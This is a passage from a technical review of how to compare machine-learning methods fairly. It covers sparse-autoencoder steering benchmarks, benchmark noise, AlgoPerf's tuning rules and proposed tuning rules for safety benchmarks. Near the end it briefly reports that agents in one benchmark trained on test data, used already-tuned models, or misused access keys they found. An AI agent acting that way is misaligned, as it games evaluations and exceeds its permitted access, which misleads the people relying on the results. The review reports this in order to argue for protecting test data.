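| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |

The paper attributes a two- to threefold improvement to filtering. At layer 31, however, the rerun without filtering already achieved three quarters of the gain over AxBench. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain the rerun's higher scores. Either could also have raised the baseline scores, but Arad and colleagues copied those from AxBench, a practice also seen in metric learning.

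Filtering also means that the filtered average covers only concepts whose features passed, while the baselines' averages cover all 500. This comparison is reasonable for a user who can choose among many features, but someone who needs to steer toward a particular concept may find that its feature has been filtered out.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. The average steering score across 30 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B rose from 0.133 to 0.328. They tested several subsets of features and kept the best one for each SAE, so selection bias probably inflates the second number. They did not compare the method with prompting or difference of means. They also found that an SAE's interpretability score, which measures how well descriptions predict when its features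 are active, was only a weak guide to steering. The more interpretable of two SAEs steered better in about 65 percent of pairs.

### What changed in the 2026 reply

Jørgensen and Hansen reported in *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026) that SAEs can outperform simple baselines after all. Instead of the machine-written descriptions, they used posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For every feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity in a post predicted the tag. They removed tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with low output scores, then kept the 50 best-matching pairs.

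| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen | Did the baselines get the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 500 feature descriptions per layer | Tags from the 50 best-matching pairs | Only prompting |
| Feature choice | The feature with that description | Best match to a tag, plus an output-score filter | No |
| Strength | 14 values, chosen on 5 instructions | 20 values, chosen by cross-validation on 20 instructions | No |
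| Intervention | Add the feature's direction | Fix the feature at a set value | No |
| Autoencoder | Less sparse, layers 20 and 31 | Sparsest available, layers 17 and 32 | No |
| Score | Harmonic mean of three ratings | The same | – |

The new features and labels probably explain most of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen got worse results when they tested 100 random features with their old descriptions. Features chosen by the new procedure also steered better than random ones when both kept their old descriptions, so simpler labels don't explain all of the improvement. Sparser autoencoders made little difference, and the output score helped only modestly.

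The method for choosing the strength changed less than the paper suggests. The paper says that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for every concept. The new search is finer and uses more instructions. Holding the feature at a fixed value is unlikely to be the cause either, because doing so in AxBench roughly halved the SAEs' score, from 0.165 to 0.088.

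With these changes, SAEs reached about the level of LoRA on several forums. But LoRA's score came from AxBench, where it had been trained and tested on different concepts. Prompting was the only baseline Jørgensen and Hansen reran, and it also improved with the new labels and still won. Steering nearly matched prompting when rated only on whether the concept was present, so much of the remaining gap comes from damage to the answer's fluency or relevance.

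The paper's title therefore claims more than its experiments establish. The experiments show that well-chosen SAE features steer far better than AxBench suggested, but not that SAEs beat difference of means or LoRA under equal conditions, because nobody ran those two methods on the new concepts. The tagged posts would have made the comparison easy, since difference of means needs only texts with and without a tag. An SAE that depends on thousands of tagged posts also loses its main practical advantage over such methods, which is not needing labels.

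The selection of pairs also favors the SAE, because a search over all features and tags finds the concepts that the SAE represents best, and no similar search picked the 50 best concepts for LoRA. Tuning on the reported data does not fully explain the result, however, since Jørgensen and Hansen set their thresholds using layer 32 and seven forums and kept layer 17 and four other forums for testing. They did not manage to steer a Llama model well with the same approach.

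An under-tuned new method is harder to correct than an under-tuned baseline. A critic can correct a baseline by giving it the same search that the new method had, but there is no equivalent limit on further tuning of the new method. Its defenders can keep changing the features, labels and strengths until it wins, and each change is another trial. AxBench's negative result applies to SAEs with automatic descriptions and no filter, while the replies apply to SAEs after a search that most of the baselines did not get.

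### Adding an option instead of holding a contest

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on probing, using 113 yes-or-no classification datasets on questions such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five ordinary classifiers trained directly on the activations, each with ten configurations.

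Besides comparing averages, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries several methods on each dataset and keeps the one with the best validation score. They measured the test score of the chosen method twice, once with SAE probes among the options and once without. This comparison, which they call the "quiver of arrows", tests whether adding SAE probes to the practitioner's existing methods is worthwhile.

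Comparing two methods by their average scores can miss one that is useful on only some datasets. Suppose an ordinary probe scores 0.90 on each of ten datasets, and an SAE probe scores 0.80 on nine of them and 0.96 on the tenth. The SAE probe averages only 0.816, but if validation data correctly identify the better probe for each dataset, using both raises the average to 0.906. Scoring the chosen probes on a separate test set also guards against selection bias from trying many SAEs, because an SAE probe chosen for a lucky validation score improves the result only if it also does better on the test set.

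With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test score. An extra option can lower test scores when validation scores are noisy, as overtuning can. SAE probes also gave no meaningful average improvement when the team cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class rare.

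When the training data was mislabeled or the type of text changed, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so the team compared single methods directly. Logistic regression did better on average in both cases. One SAE feature recognized the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99, but scored only 0.64 after translation into French.

Another of their experiments shows that the result depends on which baselines are included. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets. That share rose to 19.6 percent when the SAE probes could use every token and the baselines still read only the last one. It fell to 8.7 percent after the team added a baseline that could also use every token.

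Kantamneni and colleagues chose which SAEs to use partly from average test scores, which should have helped the SAE probes. But they fitted only logistic regressions to the SAE features, while the baselines included four other types of classifier. They accept that a better SAE probe might win, and ask that baselines get equal effort.

### Reading a published gap

SAE researchers also compare SAEs with one another, mostly using a suite of tests called SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) evaluated one unchanged SAE five times with different random seeds, so any difference between the scores is noise from the benchmark.

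If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, the threshold for comparing two SAEs that were each evaluated once is

2.78 × s√2 ≈ 3.93s

This is the seed calculation from reinforcement learning without the allowance for statistical power. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise.

| Benchmark | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
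|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Older sparse probing test, 1 feature | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), 10 features | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), 500 features | 0.022 | 0.086 |

A gap of 0.01 on sae-probes is therefore better evidence of a difference than a gap of 0.05 on SCR with 500 features. Averaging several evaluations lowers the threshold. Chanin gives thresholds of roughly 1.6s for three evaluations of each SAE and 1.0s for five, but his formula gives about 2.3s and 1.5s, so five evaluations would lower the last threshold in the table to about 0.03.

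The thresholds come from one SAE for Gemma-2-2B and can be far off for others. For SCR with 500 features, the standard deviation was 0.007 on an SAE for Llama and 0.060 on one for GPT-2, so the smallest reliable gap ranges from 0.03 to 0.24.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) includes two SAEs with the same data budget, one trained on randomly chosen data and the other on data chosen by a different rule. On a probing test with one feature, the random-data SAE scores 0.716 and the other scores 0.774. If each score comes from one evaluation, the gap of 0.058 is well above the threshold of 0.035. On targeted probe perturbation (TPP) with 20 features, the random-data SAE leads by 0.133 to 0.073. That gap of 0.060 is slightly larger, but it is inconclusive because Chanin's noise figures imply a threshold of about 0.063 for this test.

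Even the probing gap is evidence only about these two trained SAEs. To see how much retraining matters, Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each. On the older one-feature probing test, a different variant won with each seed. Only seven of 34 measures reliably separated the variants, and four of those seven were measures of how accurately the SAE rebuilds the activations.

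### Which benchmarks to trust

Because a precise benchmark can still measure the wrong thing, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from known features, so he could check how many of those features each SAE had found. Sparse probing scores generally rose with SAE quality.

SCR and TPP did much worse. SCR trains a classifier that confuses two attributes, such as profession and gender, then switches off the features most associated with the unwanted one and measures how much of the bias disappears. With ten features switched off, a perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones, and with 500, better SAEs tended to score lower. TPP switches off the features for one class and checks whether only that class's classifier loses accuracy. With ten features switched off, its score was almost unrelated to how closely an SAE matched the true features, and with 50 or more, it fell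 as real SAEs received more training. Chanin recommends avoiding both metrics.

Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable benchmark in the suite. It uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues, while the older probing test uses five. However, it tests only the half of the SAE that detects features. When he shuffled the directions in W_dec, so that every feature pointed the wrong way, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881. Steering uses those directions, so a high sae-probes score is not evidence that an SAE can steer a model. RAVEL tests whether editing features can change one fact about a city without changing others, and its main score fell from 0.697 to 0.290 after the same shuffle. RAVEL requires a real language model, so Chanin could not check it against known features.

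The audit did not cover AxBench. The best available indication of AxBench's noise is the unfiltered rerun by Arad and colleagues, in which the SAE scores rose by 0.10 and 0.25. Difference of means had led the SAEs by only 0.13 and 0.02 on the same two layers, so the order of these two methods is uncertain until someone reruns them together. Prompting had led by about 0.9, far more than noise of this size could explain.

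## Comparison rules for benchmarks of safety methods

A safety method is a technique meant to make an AI system less likely to cause harm, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, removing dangerous knowledge from it or having a second model check its outputs. Researchers usually test these methods with a safety benchmark, a collection of prompts or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses. Unlearning methods are safety methods, and their ranking changed with the learning rate and the formula for combining scores. A benchmark that ranks safety methods therefore needs rules for tuning them as well as good prompts. Two large reviews from 2026 found many faults in existing safety benchmarks, but neither proposed such rules.

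### What safety benchmarks report

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks. In 79 percent of them, the main or only score was the share of responses that passed or failed. Of the benchmark papers, 94 percent acknowledged uncertainty, but typically in a disclaimer. Some gave confidence intervals, and few repeated the evaluation. The noise is often large. With 200 prompts, a measured failure rate of 10 percent has a standard error of about 2 points, not counting variation between training runs.

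In *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 benchmarks and found that scores with the same name often measure different things. A "safety score" may be the share of cases in which a model withholds specified information, or a weighted average of medical criteria. Some refusal rates count refusals of harmful requests and others count refusals of harmless ones, so a method that refuses everything would rank first on one kind of benchmark and last on the other.

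Many benchmarks are also poorly maintained. Of the 195 benchmarks, Solanke classed the code repositories of 137 and the datasets of 96 as stale. A team that cannot run old code is likely to copy the old baseline score, as happened in metric learning. Most of the benchmarks (170) were resources for evaluation only, so researchers may choose configurations on the test prompts unless they set aside separate data.

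The ten recommendations by Yu and colleagues include recording random seeds, model versions, system prompts and the version of any judge model. Solanke's three recommendations cover metric definitions, audits of coverage and maintenance. None of the thirteen deals with search spaces, tuning budgets or equal treatment of baselines, probably because most safety benchmarks score finished models. A customer can choose between two products without knowing how many configurations each developer tried, but a researcher needs that information to choose a training method.

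Scores for products can also include factors unrelated to the method. For example, Yu and colleagues estimated the potential harm from chatbots' answers to American teenagers about suicide attempts. Their estimate for GPT-5.6-sol was about 14 times as high as for Claude Sonnet 5, although both models fell below the quality threshold in 12.5 percent of cases. Most of the gap comes from the assumed shares of users, 59 percent for GPT-5.6-sol and 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. The estimates may help a health agency decide where to act first, but they do not show which model responds more safely.

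### How AlgoPerf compares training algorithms

The most developed model for comparison rules comes from optimizer research. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a benchmark run by a working group of the industry association MLCommons. The paper argued that researchers have a conflict of interest when they control the baselines for their own algorithm, and that a competition with shared rules would produce better evidence than further critical re-tests.

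One of their experiments shows how easily researchers can weaken a baseline by accident. They defined two reasonable search spaces for AdamW, a narrow one and a wide one that contained it. With 20 trials, the narrow space gave better results on all eight workloads. On one image classifier, the median error was 22.0 percent with the narrow space and 23.6 percent with the wide one. Only about a tenth of random draws from the wide space have both a learning rate and a weight decay within the narrow ranges, so 20 trials include about two such draws.

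Dahl and colleagues also showed that two runs are comparable only if researchers tuned them for the same goal. They trained an image classifier with the same AdamW hyperparameters for 233,333 steps and for 186,666 steps. The median errors were 22.6 and 22.7 percent, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. A researcher who wants the lowest possible error will choose the longer run. A new method that then reaches the same error in 20 percent fewer steps may be faster only because its schedule is shorter.

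AlgoPerf sets a target score for each workload and measures the time a method takes to reach it on standard hardware, originally a machine with eight V100 GPUs. Entrants control the update rule, the selection of training data and the batch size, but they cannot change the model or speed up the underlying software. The organizers chose clock time over training steps because the work per step can vary widely between algorithms.

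The two contests correspond to two of the meanings of "better" in the opening section. In the *external tuning* contest, entrants supply one search space for all workloads. In the first competition, the organizers drew five configurations from that space, trained with each and kept the fastest time. They repeated this five times with new seeds and used the median of the five results. In the *self-tuning* contest, an entry gets no separate trials. It either uses the same configuration everywhere or tunes itself during the run, and all of that time counts.

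To discourage algorithms that suit only the published workloads, the organizers also prepared altered versions, for example with a different activation function. They chose which versions to use only after entrants had submitted their final code. An algorithm that failed on an altered workload lost its score on the original.

The final score rewards reliability as well as speed. For each workload, the organizers divide an entry's time to reach the target by the fastest entry's time. They compute the share of workloads on which this ratio is at most τ, and average that share over τ from 1 to 4. If an entry is fastest on one of two workloads and takes twice the fastest time on the other, the share is 0.5 for τ between 1 and 2 and 1 for τ between 2 and 4, so its score is (0.5 + 2)/3, or 0.83. If the entry never reaches the target on the second workload, its score is 0.5.

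### Results of the competition

The first competition had 18 entries from ten teams. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* that Distributed Shampoo, which like Muon treats weight matrices as a whole, won the external tuning contest. It was about 28 percent faster on average than tuned NAdamW (NAdam with weight decay). Schedule-Free AdamW, which needs no preset learning rate schedule, won the self-tuning contest. It was the only entry in that contest to beat the baseline, and it was about 8 percent faster.

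Schedule-Free AdamW was also about 10 percent faster than the externally tuned baseline on the seven workloads that both completed. It used one machine, whereas the external contest simulates five machines trying configurations in parallel. Methods rarely win with a smaller tuning budget, and this win is stronger evidence than one with a larger budget would be.

Distributed Shampoo won through consistency, with the best time on only two of the eight workloads. CASPR Adaptive had the third-best average speedup even though it got a valid time on only four workloads, because the average penalizes a failure only mildly. A safety benchmark that averages over kinds of harm could hide failures in the same way.

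Under these rules, scoring an external tuning entry took 350 training runs and about 3,469 hours on an eight-processor machine. Dropping the altered workloads would have swapped only two entries in the external tuning ranking, so Kasimbeg and colleagues proposed replacing them with one or two ordinary workloads. They also judged that three repetitions would be enough instead of five, which would reduce the computation by 40 percent. They acknowledge that the small effect on the ranking doesn't prove the altered workloads were useless, because entrants who knew about them may have avoided specialized algorithms.

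*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer round that compared 13 self-tuning entries on nine workloads. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first. The second-place entry was nominally AdEMAMix, but its distinctive slow average was set to phase in over 500,000 steps, and no workload ran for much more than 100,000, so it was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that did use the slow average came twelfth. Readers of a leaderboard that listed only names and scores would have credited AdEMAMix with a result that came from the AdamW baseline.

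The 2026 study also tried 100 configurations of each of four methods. The table gives the time limit divided by the time to the target, averaged over the workloads, so higher is better. Some of the times are extrapolated, and each score is the best of 100 trials, so selection bias probably inflates it.

| Method | Hyperparameters tuned | Best single configuration for all workloads | Best configuration for each workload |
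|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 3 | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 5 | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| DiLoCo, on one machine | 4 | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 0.58 | 1.40 |

Muon was clearly best when tuned separately for each workload, but NAdamW was slightly ahead when all workloads shared one configuration. DiLoCo, which came last on the leaderboard, had the highest expected score with up to five trials, because only 1 percent of its configurations did very badly, compared with 70 percent or more for the others. So three of the four methods look best under some reasonable tuning rule. Kasimbeg and colleagues note that any finite budget puts methods with more hyperparameters at a greater disadvantage.

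### Variation that seeds and confidence intervals miss

AlgoPerf repeats its searches with new seeds, which takes more compute than most research groups have. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) studied what a comparison with less compute leaves out. They changed one source of randomness at a time on five tasks involving images, language and proteins, and measured how much the score varied. The choice of data for training and testing caused the most variance. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and randomness in the hyperparameter search caused about as much as the starting weights.

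The ideal comparison repeats everything, including the search. With T trials per search and k repetitions, this takes about k × T training runs. The usual shortcut is to search once and then train the chosen configuration k times, which takes only k + T. The k results then share whatever luck the search had, so they are correlated. If V is the variance of one result and ρ the average correlation between results, the variance of their average is

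V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k

As the number of repetitions k grows, the variance of their mean approaches ρV instead of zero, where V is the variance of a single repetition and ρ is the correlation between any two. If the correlation is 0.2, the mean of any number of repetitions is no more precise than the mean of five independent ones.

In the experiments, 100 runs that varied only the starting weights gave an estimate at best about as precise as two complete repetitions. Varying the data, the order of the examples and everything else except the hyperparameter search gave a much more precise estimate with no extra computation. A hundred of these runs took 21 hours, while a hundred complete repetitions took 1,070 hours.

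Bouthillier and colleagues also propose declaring method A better than method B only if it wins at least 75 percent of paired runs and a confidence interval for that share excludes 50 percent. In simulations, this rule missed about 30 percent of meaningful improvements and falsely reported one about 5 percent of the time. Comparing single runs missed about 75 percent and falsely reported one about 10 percent of the time.

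These calculations take the search space as given, but in the dispute over Adam the conclusion depended on which search space was used. Cooper and colleagues argue that statistics cannot capture the uncertainty this choice creates, because researchers do not draw their search spaces at random from a known distribution. They instead model an adversary who picks the search space and the seeds to produce a desired conclusion within a limited computing budget.

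The strict version of their defense requires every group of K trials in a large random search to support the conclusion. The number of groups needed to guarantee protection grows only with the square root of the adversary's budget, but it is also multiplied by e^(γK/2), where e^γ is the largest ratio between the probabilities that two permitted search distributions give to the same configuration. With groups of 20 trials, this multiplier is 2.7 if the probabilities may differ by about 10 percent (γ = 0.1) and about 22,000 if they may differ by a factor of 2.7 (γ = 1). The guarantee is therefore practical only if researchers have nearly agreed on the search space beforehand.

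### Rules for tuning safety methods

The proponents of each method should declare its search space before anyone sees the results, by publishing the range and distribution of every hyperparameter. Cooper and colleagues add that proponents should also explain their choices. Declaring the space in advance prevents a researcher from adjusting the ranges until the preferred method wins. But a poorly chosen range can ruin a good method's results. Many of the searches for preference tuning and unlearning found their best value at the edge of the range, so the declaration should also include a rule for widening it, and the extra trials should count toward the budget.

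Every method, including the baseline, should then be tuned equally. At a minimum, this means giving each the same number of trials and the same total compute, or reporting both when they cannot be equal. In the opening example, giving one method ten trials and the other only one reversed the ranking. With equal tuning, comparing a new method with an existing one takes nearly as much compute as developing the new one. Benchmark organizers can avoid repeating this work by tuning the common baselines once and publishing all the trials, provided that later entrants use the same model, data and hardware.

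Benchmarks should also score each method at several tuning budgets, for instance after one, five and twenty trials. A small company adding a safeguard to its chatbot may be able to afford only five trials, and the DiLoCo result shows that its best choice may differ from a large developer's. With random search, the scores for smaller budgets can be computed from the twenty trials already run, so they need no extra training. The results will be more complicated, since different methods may win at different budgets.

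Researchers must choose each method's configuration without using the final test prompts. This removes the advantage of a lucky score on those prompts and, in safety benchmarks, also guards against methods that learn to handle only those prompts. Setting aside prompts for validation makes the final score noisier. If a benchmark sets aside 100 of its 300 prompts, the standard error of a 10 percent failure rate rises from 1.7 to 2.1 percentage points. Some test prompts should also cover kinds of harm that are absent from the validation prompts, because a deployed safeguard will receive requests that its developers did not foresee. AlgoPerf is not a good model here because its first competition measured the time taken to reach a validation target and used no separate test score.

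After selection, researchers should retrain the chosen configuration with k fresh seeds and report only those runs, because the score that led to the choice has selection bias. The fresh runs are more informative if researchers also vary the data order and other random choices. This adds k training runs per method. For methods that need no training, such as a safety instruction in the prompt, researchers only need to repeat the evaluation, which takes much less compute.

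Safety scores can be compared only between models that are equally useful, because a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe by most measures. One solution is to score safety and usefulness together. Solanke describes a benchmark, NESSiE, that pairs each case where the model must withhold information with one where it must provide it, and gives credit only if the model gets both right. A model that is right on 90 percent of each kind could pass anywhere from 80 to 90 percent of the pairs, depending on how many of its errors fall in the same pairs. Another solution is to compare safety only among configurations that keep, say, 98 percent of the original model's ability. The trade-off frontiers used in unlearning are more informative, but they require testing many more configurations.

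Someone other than the method's author should do the tuning. In AlgoPerf, the inventors choose the search space, but the organizers draw the configurations and run them. This uses the inventors' knowledge while keeping some independence. An outsider who had to choose the search space might misuse an unfamiliar method. Defenders of sparse autoencoders made this complaint about their critics. Independent tuning also takes money and staff that most safety benchmarks lack, judging by the number of repositories that are no longer maintained. A cheaper option is for competing teams to tune their own methods under the same budget, since each team has a reason to find good settings.

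A comparison of safeguards should also give testers the same time, compute and access for each one, and report how much they had, because a safeguard that is tested less tends to look stronger.

### A design with sixty runs

Suppose researchers want to compare two ways of training a model to refuse harmful requests. They declare a search space for each method and train 20 random configurations from it. Among the configurations that leave the model useful enough, they choose the one for each method whose model refuses the largest number of harmful validation requests. They then train each chosen configuration with ten new random seeds and score the resulting models on the test requests. The search takes 40 training runs and the final measurement takes 20, for a total of 60.

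If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, the seed formula from reinforcement learning gives the smallest difference that the final runs will detect 80 percent of the time:

2.8 × 3 × √(2/10) ≈ 3.8 points

The true figure is closer to 4.0, because researchers must estimate the standard deviation from the same ten runs. A difference of 2.9 points would already be meaningful under the rule that one method should win 75 percent of paired runs, but detecting it would take about 18 seeds per method, or 76 runs in total.

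The same 60 runs could be divided differently. The last column assumes that good configurations make up a tenth of a method's search space.

| Configurations per method | Fresh seeds per method | Detectable difference | Chance of missing every good configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 2.7 points | 35% |
| 20 | 10 | 3.8 points | 12% |
| 25 | 5 | 5.3 points | 7% |

Using more seeds makes the comparison more precise but also makes it more likely that a method is badly tuned. The middle row is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows how hard the methods are to tune. If earlier work has found a narrow range of mostly good configurations, more of the runs should be used for extra seeds.

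The design does not measure how stable the selection is. Another search with 20 new configurations might choose a different winner, and the ten fresh seeds reveal nothing about this. Suppose the true quality of the chosen configuration varies between searches with a standard deviation of 1.5 points for each method. For a claim about the methods as tuned, rather than about the two chosen configurations, the detectable difference becomes

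2.8 × √(2 × (3²/10 + 1.5²)) ≈ 7.0 points

Even with an unlimited number of seeds, it would be 5.9. Running five separate searches per method and two fresh seeds after each would lower it to 4.6 but take 220 runs. A check that needs less compute is to repeatedly draw ten of the 20 trials at random, select a configuration from each draw and see how often the choice changes. This needs no new training before the final runs, although it tests the stability of a smaller search than the one the researchers used.

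The choice of test requests is another source of error. If researchers test all ten runs on the same 300 requests and the models refuse about 90 percent of them, this choice could add a standard error of up to 1.7 points to each method's average. More seeds would not reduce it. Part of this error cancels when both methods are tested on the same requests, but the rest can favor one method. Researchers can estimate the remaining error by resampling the requests. They should also rescore one unchanged model several times, as Chanin did for sparse autoencoders, to measure scoring noise. None of these checks can show that refusals on the test predict harm in real use.

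### Equal trials and unequal effort

Twenty tuning trials help a method more when its inventors have already spent years learning where to search. Dahl and colleagues concede that the tuning effort behind an algorithm is nearly impossible to quantify. If researchers try a thousand ideas on a few workloads and publish the one that works "without much tuning", they have not counted the tuning they did by choosing among those ideas.

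They answer that this hidden effort is harmless if the method also works on new problems, because users benefit from good defaults no matter how the inventors found them. Organizers of a safety benchmark should therefore include models and types of request that nobody used to develop the methods, and publish them only after the entries are final. The competition's results only modestly support this remedy, since the altered workloads barely changed the ranking. However, those workloads were small variations on known problems, and new kinds of harmful request could differ much more from the ones used in development.

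Counting compute instead of trials helps when one method's runs are longer, but neither measure accounts for prior experience with a method. Reporting results at several budgets is more useful for that. If a new method trails after five trials and leads after fifty, its inventors plausibly didn't have a good search space yet, and better defaults might close the gap. If it still trails after fifty, poor defaults are a less convincing explanation.

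### Models too large to retrain

Many safety methods can be compared without training a frontier model ten times, which nobody is likely to do. Researchers can test prompts, output filters and steering directions on one finished model, and fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than pretraining. If they can afford only three fine-tuning runs per method, the smallest difference they can detect is about 7 points by the formula. The real threshold is higher, because three runs give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation.

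A large effect can be visible with only a few runs. AlgoPerf's organizers chose three repetitions after examining thousands of runs on several workloads, and a small safety study would have less evidence to justify that number. Researchers with one run per method can at least report a comparison between two trained models and leave open whether the methods differ. Bouthillier and colleagues exclude comparisons of finished models from their framework because the test data are the only source of variation left to measure.

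Experiments on smaller models can be properly repeated, but their results may not carry over to larger ones, as the experiments with Muon and DPO showed. A reasonable plan is to run the full comparison at two or three small sizes and a few runs at the largest size the compute budget allows. The result is more credible if the methods rank in the same order at every size, but there is no good basis for extrapolating to other sizes if the order changes.

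### New methods and mature ones

Strict rules could also discourage new ideas. An older method has tested code, familiar settings and known failure modes, while a promising new one may fail for a trivial reason. The 2026 AlgoPerf results include two examples. The original Schedule-Free AdamW entry did badly on an image classifier because some running statistics came from the wrong set of weights. Correcting this made training stable. Muon scored 0.28 in one version and 0.42 in another. Better hyperparameters accounted for most of the gain, and dividing its calculations among the processors accounted for much of the rest.

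Yet new methods have won under these rules. Schedule-Free AdamW, introduced in 2024, has finished first twice. Weak results have also exposed real shortcomings. *How Far Away Are Truly Hyperparameter-Free Learning Algorithms?* (Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that claim to remove the need to tune a learning rate. With their published defaults, these methods did poorly on AlgoPerf, and a user relying on those defaults would have had the same result. A search for configurations that suited all the workloads improved them greatly, but they remained slightly behind NAdamW tuned by a similar search.

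Repeating the benchmark and letting inventors revise their entries, as AlgoPerf did, is probably the best way to protect immature methods. A single contest measures the current implementation, so a loss should not end work on the idea. For safety, some bias toward mature methods may still be acceptable, because a developer choosing a safeguard for immediate use needs one that already works reliably. A funder of research may reasonably prefer a method that does badly with five tuning trials but very well with a hundred.

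### Whether AI agents make tuning cheap

If AI agents could tune every baseline, equal effort would be much easier to provide. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving nine tuning methods 24 hours each to improve the training of a small language model. When all nine searched the same 14 hyperparameters, classical algorithms consistently beat agents that relied only on a language model. Letting the agents rewrite the training code narrowed the gap but did not close it, even with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

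The best method was a hybrid in which a classical algorithm ran the search and a language model replaced its suggestion in about 30 percent of the trials. The hybrid beat all the purely classical and purely language-model methods even when its language model had only 0.8 billion parameters. The first version of the study used only three seeds. Ferreira and colleagues later added a caveat about those results and increased the number of seeds to between five and eight, depending on the method. More capable models have appeared since, so the gap between agents and classical search may have changed.

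Automation already removes much of the human work of tuning a baseline, and that work may be the most common reason researchers don't do the tuning. In the sixty-run design, an agent could write the code, launch the jobs and check for failures, but someone would still have to pay for all sixty runs unless the agent found good configurations in fewer trials. An agent may also know good settings for established methods from published papers but lack similar information for a new method. Ferreira and colleagues withheld their detailed logs partly because future models trained on them could score artificially well on the same task.

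Agents also make it more important to protect the final test. Solanke describes PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents improve a language model with limited compute. Some agents trained on the test data, downloaded models that others had already tuned, or misused access keys they had found. An agent that tunes safety methods should therefore work without access to the test prompts, and the organizers should run the final evaluation themselves.
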